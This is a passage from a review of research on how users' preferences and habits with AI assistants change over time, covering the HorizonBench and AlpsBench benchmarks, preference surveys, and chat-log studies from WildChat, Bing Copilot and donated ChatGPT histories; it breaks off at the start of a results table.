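To check whether the content of the sentence mattered, the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant one about clearing out an email inbox. The irrelevant sentence barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 16.9 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 6.7. The content therefore clearly mattered for GPT-6 Astra, but some of Gemini 4 Argon's smaller gain may have come from adding any sentence.

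Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change reduced GPT-6 Astra's error rate from 73% to 51% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 42% to 31%. Most errors remained, so failure to infer the change explains only part of the models' difficulty. Some of the replies may not express the intended preference clearly enough. When shown a single reply and asked which preference it reflected, each model was right about 82% of the time. The models may also have picked the reply that best suited the moment, even when they knew what the user had said.

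### Why search doesn't find the change

Li and colleagues tried to filter out irrelevant material by searching the history, but all five models they tested did worse than with the full history. Each model received only the ten turns that best matched the test conversation, based on either shared words or similar meaning. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to 42.2% with the word search and to about 40% with the searches by meaning.

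The searches retrieve text that resembles the current request, but the evidence of a change often doesn't resemble it. For example, a message about nerves before a radio debate has little in common with an earlier conversation about a restaurant fire. The word search found the conversation with the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly below the 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size.

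Ten turns are a tiny part of a history with thousands, so these results don't rule out every kind of search. An assistant could run a separate search for recent events in the user's life, whatever the current request is about, but it would still have to work out what those events mean for the user's preferences.

Memory systems can try to do that in advance, as CUPMem does, but the two approaches tested here didn't help. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon take notes on the relevant conversations and told them to record any changed preference and the reason, but a model can't record a change it doesn't notice. With only these notes and the test conversation, the models scored 21.5% and 42.0% respectively, worse than when they read the conversations themselves.

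### How the filter affects the scores

If the five filter models had guessed at random, all five would have been wrong on about 33% of candidate questions (0.8⁵). Only 9.4% passed, which suggests that many of the rejected questions gave the answer away. Removing such questions makes it harder to do well without using the history.

But the filter also tends to keep questions whose correct reply looks less suitable than the alternatives. A model that picks the reply most people would like can do worse than guessing on these questions, which is probably why GPT-5 scored only 13.5%. When Li and colleagues kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. So its 52.8% on the main benchmark is a poor estimate of how often it would satisfy a user whose preferences had changed.

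Keeping only the questions that all five models fail can also concentrate mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 5% of candidate questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and all five models are marked wrong on 35% of these but only 8% of the sound questions. About 9.4% of candidates would then pass the filter, as in HorizonBench, but 19% of those would have a faulty key.

To check the answer key, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the user's old preference and what the user said in the conversation about the life event. The annotators then chose the user's new preference from the five values. A majority chose the intended preference for 86.7% of 60 questions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With so few questions, the true figure could be between about 76% and 93%. The majority matched the key on 83.3% of the questions where the event was the only evidence of the change.

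Errors in the answer key don't seem to explain the models' low scores. All three annotators agreed with the key on 42 questions, and the 25 models still averaged only 29.9% on these. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 33.3%. The annotators had a much easier task than the models, though, because they didn't have to find the relevant conversation or match a preference to a reply.

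### Whether the errors show a failure to update

The 2.7-point gap is small compared with the test's overall difficulty. Models also got most questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so preference change can't be their main problem. Li and colleagues accept that finding the right information is a separate difficulty. In a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the gap widened to 5.7 points. A wider gap is expected if trouble finding information had partly hidden the effect of a change in the longer histories, but the shorter version used different questions, and only 233 of them were about changed preferences.

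The extra errors that chose the old preference come almost entirely from questions written by o3, where the old preference accounted for 38.2% of errors. It accounted for 25.7% on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, about what would be expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Together, these two models wrote more than three-quarters of the benchmark.

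Other results suggest a stronger pull towards the old preference. In the 200-question experiment, which drew on all three generators, the old preference accounted for 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's with the full history. With the looser filter, the average share across the 25 models was 54.3%. The strict filter may hide some of the effect by selecting questions where another wrong reply looks especially attractive. The multiple-choice format may hide more of it, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B on ICF-Bench.

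A model may favour the old preference without treating it as current. The old preference appears in the history, whereas some of the other wrong options may not, so a model with only partial recall of the conversations could choose it because it matches something in them. Li and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by counting how often each preference came up. If the models favoured whichever preference was mentioned more often, they should have done better when the new preference came up more often than the old one. They did worse on the questions from two of the three generators, and only slightly better on those from the third.

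The number of mentions is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, but models might still be more likely to choose an option because it appeared in the history at all. Researchers could test this by adding a wrong option that appears in the history but was never the user's preference, such as something the user's friend likes. If models chose it as often as the old preference, the errors would be due more to familiarity than to a failure to update.

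### Whether an event settles what someone wants

The generator invents both the events and the new preferences they cause. In the example above, the restaurant fire changes the tone the user wants from serene to joyful. Another restaurant owner might want more calm after a fire, or the same tone as before. The annotators' answers show that people can usually guess which change the generator produced, but they don't show that the event would change a real person's preferences in that way.

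Keeping the old preference can also be the best guess. Suppose 30% of people who start a new job like Ana's then want answers of a different length. An assistant that knew nothing else about the user would be right 70% of the time if it kept to the old length. A benchmark question about someone whose preference did change would count this as a mistake.

When the evidence is this uncertain, the assistant could check with the user before acting, as most people in the study by Dey and colleagues would probably want. Each option in HorizonBench reflects a single value, so a model can't get credit for checking. How much this matters depends on how often life events change what people want, which researchers can learn only by asking the same people more than once.

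## Repeated surveys of people's preferences

Li and colleagues surveyed the same people for 13 weeks to set the rate at which preferences change in HorizonBench, and released the survey answers with the benchmark.

### The survey behind HorizonBench

The 160 participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Some were concrete, such as those about food, crowds and times of day, and others concerned values and habits, such as planning, risk and styles of work.

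Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated them. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six preferences again. In all, they gave 83,024 ratings.

The group was unusual in that all but one of the 160 participants said they were between 18 and 39, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living might answer more consistently than others, or more hastily.

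### Which events count as a change

Li and colleagues compare the six ratings from before an event with the six from two weeks later. They count the event as having changed the participant's preferences if two to five ratings moved by at least three points in either direction. They chose this range because HorizonBench's generator changes two to five related preferences at a time.

Suppose Ana and Ben both take part, and each plans a first camping trip.

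| Preference | Ana, before and after | Ana's change | Ben, before and after | Ben's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exercise | 3, 6 | 3 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| Early mornings | 2, 5 | 3 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| Quiet places | 5, 6 | 1 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| Crowds | 4, 3 | 1 | 5, 3 | 2 |
| Planning ahead | 6, 6 | 0 | 6, 4 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar destinations | 5, 5 | 0 | 4, 6 | 2 |

Ana's trip counts because two of her ratings moved by three points. Ben's doesn't, although his ratings moved by 12 points in total and Ana's by eight. A trip that moved a single rating by five points, or all six by three, wouldn't count either.

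Participants gave all six ratings both times for 470 events that had happened or were under way. By this rule, 17.5% of these events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that passed the three-point threshold moved by 3.64 points on average. This average excludes smaller changes, so it doesn't estimate how far preferences typically move.

The rate depends heavily on the threshold:

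| Minimum move | Events that count | Average number of ratings that moved this far | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

A large change in a rating isn't necessarily a reversal. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 has lost a strong liking but doesn't dislike the thing. Ben's two-point change on exercise took him from mild dislike to mild liking, which could matter more when an assistant plans his weekend.

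### Whether the events caused the changes

The published results don't show that the events caused the changes. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving by three points or more for no lasting reason, about 18% of events would still count, which is close to the observed rate. The observed large moves were somewhat more clustered, with 2.61 per counted event rather than the 2.2 that independent noise would produce. An event that affects several related preferences would cause clustering, but so would a few participants who answer carelessly.

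Li and colleagues report no retest after a day or two, when real change would be unlikely, so the level of noise is unknown. They also don't report how much preferences moved without an event. They left delayed and cancelled events out of the calculation, but these would make a useful comparison. If 12% of cancelled trips were followed by the same pattern of moves, taking the trip might explain only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. Researchers could use the released data to make this comparison and to check how much the 52 regular ratings moved from one survey to the next.

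Even that comparison would have weaknesses. The reasons people cancel plans, such as illness, can affect their preferences too. Participants also chose the six preferences they thought the event might affect, and may have reported the change they expected.

The 17.5% figure doesn't show whether the changes lasted, because it uses only two ratings of each preference. Participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, so the dataset could show how many of the large changes lasted.

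At each survey, participants also predicted their own future ratings. Li and colleagues note that these forecasts could test for projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. They don't report how accurate the forecasts were. That accuracy matters for HorizonBench, which often requires a model to infer a new preference from an event alone. If people can't predict how an event in their own life will change their preferences, it is hardly reasonable to expect an assistant that knows less about them to do so.

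### How much ratings move anyway

Another survey gives a rough idea of the noise. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, had 2,058 US adults answer 88 questions a second time, two to four weeks after the first. They scored agreement as

1 − (difference between the two answers) / (range of possible answers)

The average was 81.7%, which would mean an average difference of about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, where the range is six. In the HorizonBench survey, ratings moved by an average of about 1.0 point in the 69.6% of events that count at the one-point threshold (3.92 × 1.57 / 6). Moves of about a point may therefore be mostly noise. The comparison is loose because Toubia and colleagues repeated questions about judgement and buying decisions, many of them yes-or-no.

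*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people answered the same questions ten times in two weeks about which patient should receive a kidney, with only the order of presentation changing. Ten answers to the same question can show how much a person's answers normally vary.

People's ratings of AI answers can be very inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, and it used only the 291 clearest preferences out of 821 judgements to build and test its model. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also compared 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs.

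### Effects of wording

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request is. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent despite different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

Some of that is probably ordinary noise, which can't be measured directly because nobody rated the same wording twice. The average ratings help to separate noise from the effect of wording. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. The differences mostly cancelled out, as random errors would. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages differed by 14.9 points. Here,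 the wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

The researchers also ran their own survey, with only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the pairs. With so few people and requests, this is weak evidence about how large such effects usually are.

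These ratings show that if researchers reword a question between survey rounds, they may mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in preference. But the ratings are of harm, so they don't show how much wording affects what people want from an assistant.

### State and trait on Reddit

Li and colleagues cite Harry and colleagues as evidence that a person's current state can matter more than their stable traits. That study used 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with each person's three posts taken from different communities. Two text-analysis methods extracted features from each post. GPT-4o then used these features to answer questionnaires as if it were the author, which produced scores on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

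The researchers treated each score as a sum:

score = trait + state + error

The trait is the person's stable level, and the state is how they differ from it in a given community. Harry and colleagues found that 72–74% of the variance was within people and 26–28% between them. They call the within-person part "state", but *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that it also includes error.

The error may be large. The two methods should give similar scores for the same post on the same scale, but their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06.

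The between-person share is also hard to interpret. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates it. If they calculated it from the variance of each person's average, it would be 25% even if people had no stable differences, because averaging three unrelated scores leaves a third of their variance, and (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%. The reported shares for individual scales range from 25% to 31%.

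Harry and colleagues argue that the within-person variation is more than noise because it follows expected patterns. For example, posts in a forum for people considering suicide scored higher on neuroticism. This suggests that the scores reflect something about the situation, though that may be the topic of the post as much as the author's state of mind.

The study compares people across communities and doesn't measure change over time, and nobody asked those people about their preferences. It supports testing models in varied situations, but benchmark designers can't use it to decide how often a preference should change or to estimate how much of a user's behaviour depends on context.

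### Preferences about assistants

People's preferences for how an assistant behaves can change just because they get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

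In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. There was no clear difference in how helpful people found the two kinds, and this didn't change significantly over the month.

The seven-point narrowing equals about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, far below the HorizonBench survey's threshold. Some participants may have changed much more than the average. Each participant used only one version, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have switched from preferring a warm assistant to preferring a cold one.

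### What rate of change is realistic

HorizonBench's generator gives each life event a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, which is within the survey's confidence interval. This is probably too high a rate of lasting change for ordinary planned events, because the survey figure includes noise and covers preferences that participants had picked as likely to be affected. But the survey's rule does not count changes to a single preference, and a planned new experience may affect people less than a bereavement or a divorce. Until researchers have measured the noise, designers could treat 15% as the upper limit for ordinary events and also test lower rates.

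Most preferences should survive most events. In the survey, large moves in counted events made up only about 8% of all before-and-after comparisons (0.175 × 2.61 / 6). In HorizonBench, 59% of the questions are about preferences that changed. That many helps researchers compare changed and unchanged preferences, but an assistant trained on the same mixture might learn to abandon old preferences too easily.

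The size of the changes should vary too. Every change in HorizonBench replaces a preference with a clearly different one, but in the survey, small changes were much more common than large ones. A more realistic simulated user would usually change their preferences slightly, sometimes change them back, and occasionally answer inconsistently even though their preferences hadn't changed.

Even a well-measured rate of preference change for food or planning might not apply to preferences about an assistant's answers. HorizonBench tests such preferences, such as whether a user wants a story or a list of steps, but none of the survey's 13 categories covers them. Most people have had years to learn whether they like spicy food, but many have never considered whether they like advice in numbered steps, so these preferences may be less settled and depend more on the request. They may also shift as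 the novelty of an assistant wears off, without any event in the user's life. These differences could make the rate of lasting change either higher or lower.

Researchers could measure changes in people's preferences directly by having them compare the same pairs of answers every two weeks, with some pairs repeated within a few days to estimate the noise. Chat logs can show whether people's behaviour towards assistants is stable over longer periods, but they rarely include repeated ratings of the same answer.

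## What chat logs show about how users change

In the 13-week survey, people stated directly what they liked. Chat logs can cover more people over longer periods, but they record what users did with an assistant and don't show which answers those users would have preferred.

Users' behaviour and preferences can change independently. When Ana moves from the hospital to the policy institute, she starts asking about legislation instead of suppliers. She could have changed tasks and still wanted short answers. She now wants long ones, but her wording doesn't show this if she still opens every message with "Can you tell me about".

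### WildChat and its users

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In return, users agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. The first full release covers April 2023 to May 2024.

WildChat's users didn't need an account, so researchers have to rely on the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to follow one person. The dataset replaces each address with a hash, a code that hides the address but is the same every time that address appears. The release covers 204,736 different addresses.

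A hashed IP address doesn't reliably identify one person. Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. If Ana used WildChat at home and at the hospital, she would probably appear as two users, one who always wants long answers and one who always wants short ones. If her colleagues shared the hospital's connection, they would all appear as one user whose tastes kept changing.

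Zhao and colleagues expect the data to over-represent IT workers and members of the Reddit communities where people shared the link. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of users in a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, had only one conversation. Studies of how users change therefore rely on the small, unusually persistent minority who returned. These limits also matter for benchmarks built from real logs, such as AlpsBench in the next section.

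### Small changes in people, larger changes in the population

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Account logins and cookies identified these users more reliably than IP addresses would have. To focus on people near the start of their use, the researchers excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from one to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few frequent users. A separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day showed how use changed across the whole population.

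They measured five aspects of use:

- intensity, such as the number of messages per conversation
- linguistic complexity, using average sentence length
- task completion, meaning whether the assistant did what the user asked
- intent, with nine categories such as looking up a fact or generating text
- domain, with 30 subject areas such as travel or programming.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the last three, and its completion labels are the least reliable. When the two researchers labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves, they agreed on only 62%, mostly because they differed on how to label conversations without a clear task, such as when a user just says "Hi". They therefore interpret completion as a rough sign of how concrete the user's task was.

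Hicke and Tomlinson divided each Copilot user's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Sentences became 6–10% longer, and completion rose by 0–2%. Changes in the population over the same period were about three times as large, and differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large. Frequent users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, so they hadn't simply learned to use Copilot that way.

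Across the population of Copilot users, the share of conversations in which people looked up a fact fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, and the share in which they generated text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Newcomers account for most of this shift. When the researchers grouped short-term users by the date of their first conversation, those who joined later were already using Copilot in line with the shift.

Suppose an assistant has 100 users in April, and each asks for a piece of writing in 20% of requests. By September, each of them asks for writing in 22% of requests, and 100 new users have joined who each ask for it in 40%. Everyone makes the same number of requests.

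| Group | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| 100 early users | 20% | 22% |
| 100 new users | Not yet using it | 40% |
| Everyone | 20% | 31% |

The overall share rises by 11 points, although nobody's own share rises by more than two.

Averages can also stay steady while individuals change a lot. The early users would still average 22% if half of them had doubled their share to 40% and the other half had cut theirs to 4%. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that users may have moved in different directions. This matters for judging benchmarks because users in PersonaMem and HorizonBench don't all change in the same way. If real people's habits also changed in such different ways, the averages in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* might hardly move.

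Even if every user's habits were stable, their preferences might still change. None of the five measures records which of two answers a user would prefer. Someone could look up facts on Copilot for six months and, halfway through, start wanting sources with every answer.

### The same measures on WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M. They first removed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, such as those linked to more than three countries, and conversations from September 2024 onwards, when automated use surged. Across the whole dataset, 39% of conversations begin with a long block of text that appears in at least 100 conversations, which suggests that programs sent many of these messages.

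The remaining WildChat users most resembled Copilot's most frequent users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, 21.6% of WildChat conversations were about creative writing and 14.5% about programming, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% on Copilot. Individual WildChat users again usually changed much less than the population as a whole.

Copilot users' chats covered about 10–30% fewer intents and domains in their last quarter than in their first, whereas chats from WildChat users with low or medium activity covered more.

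### How people word their requests

Researchers can also study habits by separating what people ask for from how they ask. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) used language models to split the opening messages of 211,414 WildChat conversations into parts. If a user writes "Could you please shorten this email?" and pastes the email, the request is to shorten it, the email is context, and "Could you please" is part of the wording. The data are mainly in English.

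Long-term users' first requests were more often for just one or two things, without context, while their 20th more often included context. Users may have learned that context improves the answer, or they may have brought tasks that needed it, such as editing a document. Neither explanation would mean that they wanted a different kind of answer.

The same researchers then followed 7,955 users through 139,535 conversations. For this study, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They counted a request or wording as a new type if it was far enough from all the user's earlier types. For the 2,032 users with the most sustained activity, the average number of types after i conversations was roughly:

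types of request ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

These formulas give about four types of request and two types of wording after five conversations. After 20, they give about 14 types of request but only three or four of wording. Users kept bringing new tasks but did most of their experimenting with wording in the first three to five conversations. Each tended to settle into their own style rather than converge on a common one.

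This stability doesn't show that users were satisfied. The analysis covers only opening messages, and WildChat has no ratings. A user who always opens with the same phrase and then complains about the answer's length would count as stable. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who gets a mediocre summary may assume the model can't do better, and so never try asking differently.

The researchers also argue that early choices shape later ones. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. But habitually polite people would produce the same pattern. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model. However, writing "please" early on is evidence of a high baseline, so the model can't cleanly separate an existing habit from the effect of early use. They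 accept that their data can't establish causes.

Users' wording also depended on the task. It was most distinctive when they sought emotional support or company. Those messages differed from the same user's other messages nearly twice as much as when conversations were grouped at random. A benchmark that gives each user one fixed style would miss this variation, though the variation may not reflect a difference in the replies people want.

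Switching to a new model may disrupt these habits. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first GPT-4 conversations differed more in wording from the last GPT-3.5 conversations than those GPT-3.5 conversations did from one another. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users were exploring again. However, conversations further apart in time tend to differ more, and people may have used the more capable model for different tasks. A fairer test would compare users who switched with users who kept the same model over an equally long gap.

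### Fuller histories from ChatGPT

Karnam and colleagues obtained much more complete records. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to get their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. The histories contain 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and participants had been active for an average of 714 days.

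The researchers compared these histories with those of 300 WildChat users who met the same minimum level of activity. The ChatGPT conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for WildChat. The donors had used ChatGPT as usual before handing over their conversations, whereas WildChat users agreed to publication before typing anything, which may have changed how they behaved.

GPT-4o assigned each conversation to a topic. To measure how widely a participant's conversations ranged, Karnam and colleagues used Shannon diversity:

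H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of conversations on topic k. H is zero when every conversation is on the same topic and rises as conversations spread more evenly over more topics. The average H rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. With the natural logarithms used here, those values correspond to about 2.7 and 5.5 equally common topics (e^1.0 and e^1.7).

Heavier use could explain part of the increase. Someone with two conversations in a month can't have a diversity above ln 2, or 0.69, however broad their interests are.

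Participants also began to treat ChatGPT more socially. GPT-4o labelled each exchange by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion. The share of participants with at least one companion exchange in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70% between May 2024 and mid-2025. But companion exchanges made up only 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges by then, up from 5.7%. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o matched the human labels for this task 72% of the time.

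These trends could reflect changes in people's circumstances or in the product, so they don't show that people came to want a different kind of answer. A participant who starts asking about health may have fallen ill. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, brought new voice features, and companion exchanges were more common in voice conversations (35.2%) than in others (13.7%).

The assistant can also influence what users ask next. Users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT at least once in about 11% of conversations with more than one exchange before GPT-4o, and in almost 50% afterwards. If ChatGPT offers to turn a recipe into a weekly meal plan and the user says yes, the log gains a request that the user might never have thought to make.

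### Why the studies disagree about variety

The studies agree that people's habits are fairly persistent, but they seem to disagree about whether people use assistants for more things over time.

| Data | Measure of variety | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Different intents and domains in each quarter of a user's active days | Fell by about 10–30% |
| WildChat opening messages | All the types of request a user has made so far | Rose steadily |
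| Donated ChatGPT histories | Spread of a participant's conversations across topics, by date | Rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. The WildChat count is cumulative, so it can't fall. If a user makes five new types of request in one month, four in the next and three in the month after, the cumulative count rises from five to nine to twelve, while the monthly count falls. The categories also differ in breadth. Requests for a soup recipe and a wedding menu might be two types in the WildChat study, but both would probably count as "food and drink" in the Copilot study.

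The ChatGPT results are arranged by calendar date, while the Copilot results are arranged by time since each user's first day. If participants who started using ChatGPT later already had broader interests, the average would rise even if no one's interests broadened, as in the example of the 200 users. The ChatGPT study also covers nearly three years of use by committed users, while the Copilot study covers six months.

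The two groups may still have developed differently. Researchers could test this by applying the same topic labels to each person's first and last 50 conversations on both services. That would remove the effects of newcomers and heavier use, but it would still measure what people asked about, not what they wanted from the answers.

### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 80 of the donated histories to study ChatGPT's saved memories as they worked before the June 2026 update. They found 2,050 entries across 65 of the 80 people. Many of these are in effect preference tags that ChatGPT wrote about real users.

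ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This search could have missed instructions phrased differently, such as "from now on, keep it short", so 96% may be slightly too high.

Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear in the user's history, so it doesn't mean that 84% of memories were correct. The overlap was 47% with the message that triggered the memory and 63% with the user's messages in that conversation. It reached 84% only with the full history, which included earlier memories. A longer text will match more words by chance, and an earlier memory that was wrong could make a later one look well supported.

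In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased in the full history, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, partly because it didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

ChatGPT can save a request as a preference on weak evidence. For example, one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend's party.

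A memory can also be accurate when ChatGPT saves it but misleading later. One entry records that a user is preparing for a job interview, which will stop being true within weeks. About 38% of all entries record a desire (73% of the 52% that describe a mental state), but this category includes both lasting preferences and wishes or goals that the user may soon achieve or abandon.

Dash and colleagues compared the memories with the conversations but didn't ask the 80 people whether the memories were right or still applied. A later section covers a similar problem with attributes that models extract from WildChat.

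### Whom donated histories miss

Researchers can contact donors, unlike WildChat's anonymous users, so they could show donors their own saved memories and ask which ones are wrong, outdated or true only in some situations. They could also have donors make the repeated comparisons proposed in the previous section, and check whether changes in donors' choices coincide with changes in their logs.

Chat log donors are an unusual group. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Their participants came from the United States and four European countries, and only four of the 300 were 65 or older.

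For *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) collected the 2025 chat histories of 82 US adults, whom they recruited through social media and offered a report on their own use. Of these participants, 72% were under 35 and 67% had at least a bachelor's degree. Some worried about being judged, even though the researchers removed identifying details and kept only the resulting analysis. The researchers also found that exporting a history ranged from cumbersome to impossible, depending on the provider.

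Participants in *AI-Wrapped* could delete any part of their history before the analysis. This protects them, but it can distort the record. If someone removes three months of conversations about an illness, they may appear to have lost interest in health and then regained it.

Karnam and colleagues recruited only people who said they used ChatGPT, so their data also leaves out people who had given up on it. If someone left because its answers no longer suited them, that change in preference would not appear.

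## Benchmarks built from real user logs

To turn a chat log into a test, researchers have to add material, including new requests and answers that the user never saw. Language models now write most of this material, so a benchmark built on real conversations can still score models against invented preferences.

### How AlpsBench adds an answer key

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 real conversations from WildChat, each with 6 to 249 turns. The paper calls these histories long-term, but it selected them by number of turns, not by the time they span. Most WildChat users had only one conversation, so many of the histories may cover a single sitting.

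The researchers built the answer key in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-v3.2 read each conversation and drafted "memories", which are statements about the user labelled as explicit or implicit.
2. The researchers limited the number of cases in each category and kept only users with at least one implicit memory.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote new requests and reference answers based on the memories.
4. Two annotators checked each case independently, and a further round settled their disagreements.

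AlpsBench keeps only users with an implicit memory, which makes the test harder but means it can't measure how often people reveal preferences indirectly. Its annotators could judge whether a memory followed from the conversation, but they couldn't ask WildChat's anonymous users whether it was true.

AlpsBench has four tasks, each with 2,500 cases. The model extracts memories from a conversation, updates a list of memories after a new conversation, retrieves the one relevant memory among up to 1,000 random others, and uses information about the user to answer a request.

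### What models extract

DeepSeek-v3.2 had the best F1 score for extraction, 0.674, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.672. As in CUPID, F1 combines precision and recall. These scores are better than they look, because people evidently disagree about what in a conversation is worth remembering. The two annotators' lists of memories matched each other with an F1 of only 0.763. The LLM judge that matched the models' memories to the key also agreed with human experts in only 73% of extraction cases.

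Some models almost completely missed indirect information. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the direct memories but only 0.3% of the indirect ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 found 54% of the direct memories and 47% of the indirect ones, but it had also drafted the answer key. If a draft missed an implicit preference, an annotator checking it could easily have missed the preference too.

In the retrieval test, DeepSeek-v3.2 still picked the right memory from among 1,000 others 95% of the time, compared with 21% for keyword search. The other memories were chosen at random, and few users could have 1,000 memories from one conversation, so most of these memories must describe other people. Choosing between two similar memories about the same person would be harder.

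### A real history with an invented change

GPT-5.2 did best at updating, with an F1 of 0.779. Xiao and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models reach a performance limit on this task. Agreement between annotators was 0.844, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and a person is fairly small.

The score is hard to interpret. The updated list includes memories that should stay the same, so a model can get credit without detecting any change. If one of a user's five memories changes, a model that copies all five old memories gets four right, for an F1 of 0.8. Xiao and colleagues also measure whether models choose the right action (keep, add or modify), but they report this only on their online leaderboard.

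GPT-5.2 also wrote the update cases. The researchers gave it a real conversation, one of the memories and an instruction to keep, add or modify. It then wrote a later conversation in which the user's information changes or stays the same, so any changes are synthetic even though the earlier conversation is real.

AlpsBench starts from a real person's words, but like HorizonBench, it doesn't show how that person's preferences actually changed. If Ana's chats from March were in WildChat, GPT-5.2 might have continued them with a message saying she now wants long answers at work, or it could equally have had her ask for bullet points. The annotators would have checked that the new conversation supported the new memory, so both versions would have passed, regardless of what Ana actually came to want.

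Donated ChatGPT histories would be a better source of real changes than WildChat, where so few users came back.

### Memory systems and role-play

Real logs contain material that designers of invented users rarely include, such as fiction. WildChat users do a lot of creative writing, and someone who role-plays a student may be a middle-aged professional. An assistant that later helps with their CV should ignore the student persona. One part of AlpsBench tests this, and another tests whether the model uses true facts about the user. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. The researchers ran the memory systems EverMemOS and A-Mem with GPT-4.1-mini.

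| Model or system | Uses facts about the user | Keeps role-play apart from fact |
|---|---|---|
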